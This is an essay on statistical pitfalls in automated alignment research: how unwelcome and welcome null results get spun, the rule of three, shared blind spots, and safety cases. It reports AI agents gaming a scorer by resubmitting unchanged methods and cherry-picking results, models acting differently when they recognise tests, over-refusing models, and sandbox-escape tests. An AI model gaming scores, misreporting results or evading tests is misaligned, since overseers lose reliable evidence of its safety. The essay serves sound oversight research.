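Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, produces both unwelcome and welcome null results. If an agent trains a model to stop deceiving its users and sees no improvement, the result is unwelcome, and the agent may leave it out or write it up as a partial success. If an agent searches a model for dangerous behaviour and finds none, the developer would like this to be true, so the agent has little reason to hide the result and some reason to overstate it.

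Spin therefore presents the first null result as an effect and the second as proof that there is no effect. Both errors make the model look safer than the evidence warrants. Equivalence tests guard against the second.

| | "The mitigation did not work" | "We found no dangerous behaviour" |
|---|---|---|
| Likely distortion | The result disappears or becomes a partial success | The result becomes proof of safety |
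| What a reader needs to know | How many attempts the agent made | How many tests it ran, under what conditions, and how often they would catch the behaviour |
| Possible consequence | Developers rely on a safeguard that does nothing | Developers drop a safeguard they need |

The incentives can also reverse. An agent that earns credit for every flaw it finds gets none for a search that finds nothing, so it might present a harmless oddity as a danger.

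### One success in ten attempts

Suppose 10% of proposed mitigations work, and a test passes 80% of the working ones and 5% of the useless ones. Out of 1,000 mitigations, 80 of the 100 working ones and 45 of the 900 useless ones would pass. A mitigation with one reported success therefore has a 64% chance of working (80 out of 125).

Now suppose the agent ran the test ten times independently and this was the only success. The probability of exactly one success in ten is

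10 × 0.8 × 0.2⁹ ≈ 0.000004 if the mitigation works

10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.32 if it doesn't

With the same 10% starting probability, the chance that the mitigation works falls to about one in 700,000. A reader who sees only the success would still estimate 64%. A reader who knows that the agent always makes ten attempts and reports any success, but not how many succeeded, should estimate about 22%, because a useless mitigation has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten attempts.

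The near-zero figure depends on the test's power. If the mitigation has a small effect that the test would detect only 20% of the time, one success in ten attempts only slightly lowers the probability that it works, to about 9%. The nine failures are strong evidence only against an effect large enough for the test to usually detect, and they are weaker evidence if all ten attempts share a bug.

### No failures in 300 trials

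For the welcome null, the main question is how common the behaviour could be without the search finding it. If a model misbehaves at rate p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

p ≈ 3/n

This is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the true rate could still be about 1%. A model with that rate would misbehave about 10,000 times in a million tasks. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean trials.

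Many searches provide weaker evidence than their number of trials suggests. If the judge that reads the transcripts catches only half of the bad behaviour, the upper limit on its rate after 300 trials with no detections is 2%. If the 300 trials are 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, and the model's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, the evidence is closer to that from 30 trials and the limit is closer to 10%.

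Selective reporting can also produce a clean search. A model that misbehaves in 0.5% of trials has a 22% chance of showing no misbehavior in a batch of 300. With five batches, the chance that at least one is clean is 72%, although the five together would contain seven or eight cases on average. An agent might report only the clean batch without meaning to mislead, if it decided that the prompts in the other batches were faulty. The analyst agents with assigned beliefs did something similar when they checked results more closely if those results contradicted their beliefs.

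The limit also holds only for the conditions the agent tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's existing evaluations hadn't captured these failures, and it paused access. Running more trials of those evaluations might not have helped. OpenAI concluded that evaluations should match the range and length of the tasks a model will do in real use. It turned the observed failures into new tests and found that better results on them led to safer behaviour in practice.

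A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. This was a concern with GPT-6 Astra, which often expressed awareness of being tested.

### Why a mistake may cost more

In most fields, later experiments correct a false result. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps to align the next, ending with an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that this estimate could be too optimistic even if the agents don't sabotage the research.

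The first difficulty is a lack of ground truth. Developers can't safely test a powerful model by letting it do serious harm, so they have to use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on models deliberately given a flaw, and then judge what the results imply about the real model. Bowkis and colleagues call this a fuzzy task, one without clear criteria for success, and think that human judgement on such tasks is often systematically wrong. If developers train agents on human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss.

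Agents built on one model may also share blind spots, which makes a large number of clean results less reassuring. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being a schemer, and ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing a schemer. If the studies are independent and all find nothing, the probability that the model is a schemer falls to less than one in a million. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and would miss any schemer, the probability falls only to about 1.1%, and another hundred studies with that assumption would barely lower it. Bowkis and colleagues warn that such correlations can make the overall assessment badly wrong even if no individual study is.

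An agent may also be studying a system much like itself. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a target model might recognise a test written by another copy of itself. An agent could also reveal the test more obviously. Bowkis and colleagues imagine one that names its test file "scheming_test.py" and leaves it where the target can see it. An agent with the same flaw as its target might not classify the behaviour as a flaw, though this is speculation.

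The paper argues its case but doesn't measure how often automated alignment research goes wrong, and it concedes that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. It suggests ways to find out more, such as having agents redo research projects that people finished after the model's training cutoff, so that the right answer is known but the model hasn't seen it. In another proposed exercise, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team uses other agents to help find them.

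### When the outcome is measurable

Many alignment experiments have measurable outcomes, and anyone with the code can easily rerun them. An agent that hides nine failed attempts at a mitigation gains little if a reviewer can repeat the test in an hour. Several teams have automated this kind of work. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agent in Zhang, Sleight and Benton's *A3* (2026) reduced failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and political bias.

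*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It covers ten problems, including deception, sycophancy, and compliance with jailbreaks. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see one another's scores before trying again.

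For each of three to five safety benchmarks, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third gets 40%, compared with 57% under an ordinary average. If a method shows no gain on one of the benchmarks, it gets zero, so an agent can't make up for that failure with a large gain on another benchmark.

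The scores rose on all ten problems. The top method for each problem also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. If the methods had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, all ten would succeed about once in a thousand tries. The gains mostly carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and to Petri, a tool that uses one model to try to provoke bad behaviour from another in simulated conversations.

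Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. The safety researchers had up to eight hours for each idea but couldn't revise it after seeing a score. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that selecting the best score biases the agents' figure upwards, and they don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

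### What happened to the failed attempts

The study used several of the procedures that keep failures on the record. Before training, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method and why it might work. The system froze this text, so the agent couldn't change its reasoning after seeing the score. One monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data, and another checked that the paper matched the code. The published charts show the scored methods in order, including those rejected for damaging the model's other abilities.

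This is close to a preregistration with a run ledger, though the frozen papers contained no threshold for failure. A chart of scored methods also omits proposals that were never scored. In one side experiment, three teams of agents proposed 1,188 methods but trained and scored only 453.

That side experiment produced a useful negative result. Agents that optimised for a single jailbreak benchmark improved on it, but their winning methods made almost no difference on average to three unseen benchmarks. In a similar test on prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model processes), the winning method closed 71% of the gap on its own benchmark. On two others it closed 2% and −12%, where the negative figure means it did worse than no training.

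In Petri's deception test, the top-ranked method also did no better than one from the middle of the ranking. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the top method scored 5.7, the middle one 5.4 and the untrained model 7.5. The top method's earlier lead had disappeared, as we would expect if it came from luck. Chen and colleagues suggest other explanations, including a limit on how safe such small models can become. With only four methods tested on each of two problems, there is too little data to tell which explanation is right.

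Another monitor checked the agents' records for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. One agent wrote in its reasoning that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", which is unusually direct evidence of deliberate post-hoc selection. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method.

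The low rate of cheating is itself a mostly null result. Chen and colleagues don't estimate how much cheating the monitor missed, and they note that their agents weren't strongly trying to avoid detection. Claude models did the research, checked it for cheating and ran the Petri conversations, so any shared blind spot could affect all three.

### "Without degrading capabilities"

The study also contains a welcome null result, but some descriptions of it are too strong. A safety method is of little use if it ruins the model, so the team tested general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. It rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's. In its summary, Anthropic writes that Claude found fixes for all ten problems "without degrading capabilities", which is a stronger claim than this rule can support.

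Chen and colleagues are more cautious in the appendix. Instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check didn't flag these drops because, with 200 prompts, it usually catches only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. They write that the check "rules out a collapse" but doesn't certify that capability is unchanged.

Even this understates the evidence of a loss. Two confidence intervals can overlap when the difference between them is statistically significant. A direct test of the difference would have flagged drops of roughly 8 to 9 points, which all five of the larger drops exceed. And if ten improvements out of ten on the unseen benchmarks are good evidence that the methods work, ten declines out of ten are good evidence that they have a cost. (The ten comparisons in each case aren't fully independent, because several share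 a target model.)

The wording varies between versions of the study. The paper's abstract has "largely preserving general capability", while the results section of the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits "largely". The paper's title is also narrower than the blog's, limiting the claim to well-characterized failures.

A safety search can also find no problems because the model has become useless. In a week-long run on a larger model, the agents tried to fix ten problems at once. The highest-scoring version got 48.0, but the team rejected it because it refused harmless requests more often than the original model. The best version that passed every check scored 21.6. Of the 73 versions rejected in that run, 69 refused too often. The team also excluded models that produced babble, which a judge would rate as harmless, and models that had become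 better at recognising tests.

Measurable outcomes therefore help most when a null result would be unwelcome. If an agent claims that a mitigation raises a benchmark score, a reviewer can rerun the test with new seeds and new questions. If an agent reports finding no dangerous behaviour, rerunning its search can confirm only that the same search finds nothing. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and warn that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. They also didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

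The difference between the two kinds of null result may matter more as agents work on stronger models. In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version reached 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent had been optimising for that audit, so the 65% is probably somewhat too high.

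### Negative evidence in a safety case

Companies are starting to use such results in formal decisions. A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended it to training and proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

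The proposal calls for comprehensive arguments based on evidence about risk. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and investigations of misalignment incidents. An argument is hardly comprehensive if it includes tests that found no problems but omits safeguards that failed.

The clean tests need detail too. "We found no evidence of dangerous behaviour" could describe ten trials or ten million. A more useful statement would be:

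> We ran one trial in each of 300 independent scenarios lasting up to an hour and found no cases of the behaviour. When we planted it in copies of the model, our search caught it in 60% of trials. The true rate in scenarios like these could therefore be as high as 1.7%. We have not tested longer tasks. We found three cases in two earlier searches, which we describe in an appendix.

The 1.7% is the rule-of-three limit divided by the detection rate. It could still be too low, because behaviour that arises naturally may be harder to catch than behaviour researchers planted. Deciding how similar the two are is one of the fuzzy judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

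OpenAI's later post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases, requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and holds a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. The company also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems where it trains new models. If they fail, that is another welcome null result, but it applies only to attackers about as capable as the models tested. A more capable successor might get out, and a weakness that all the attacking models overlook would remain. Reviewers could judge this result better if they knew how many attempts the teams made and how far the most successful got.
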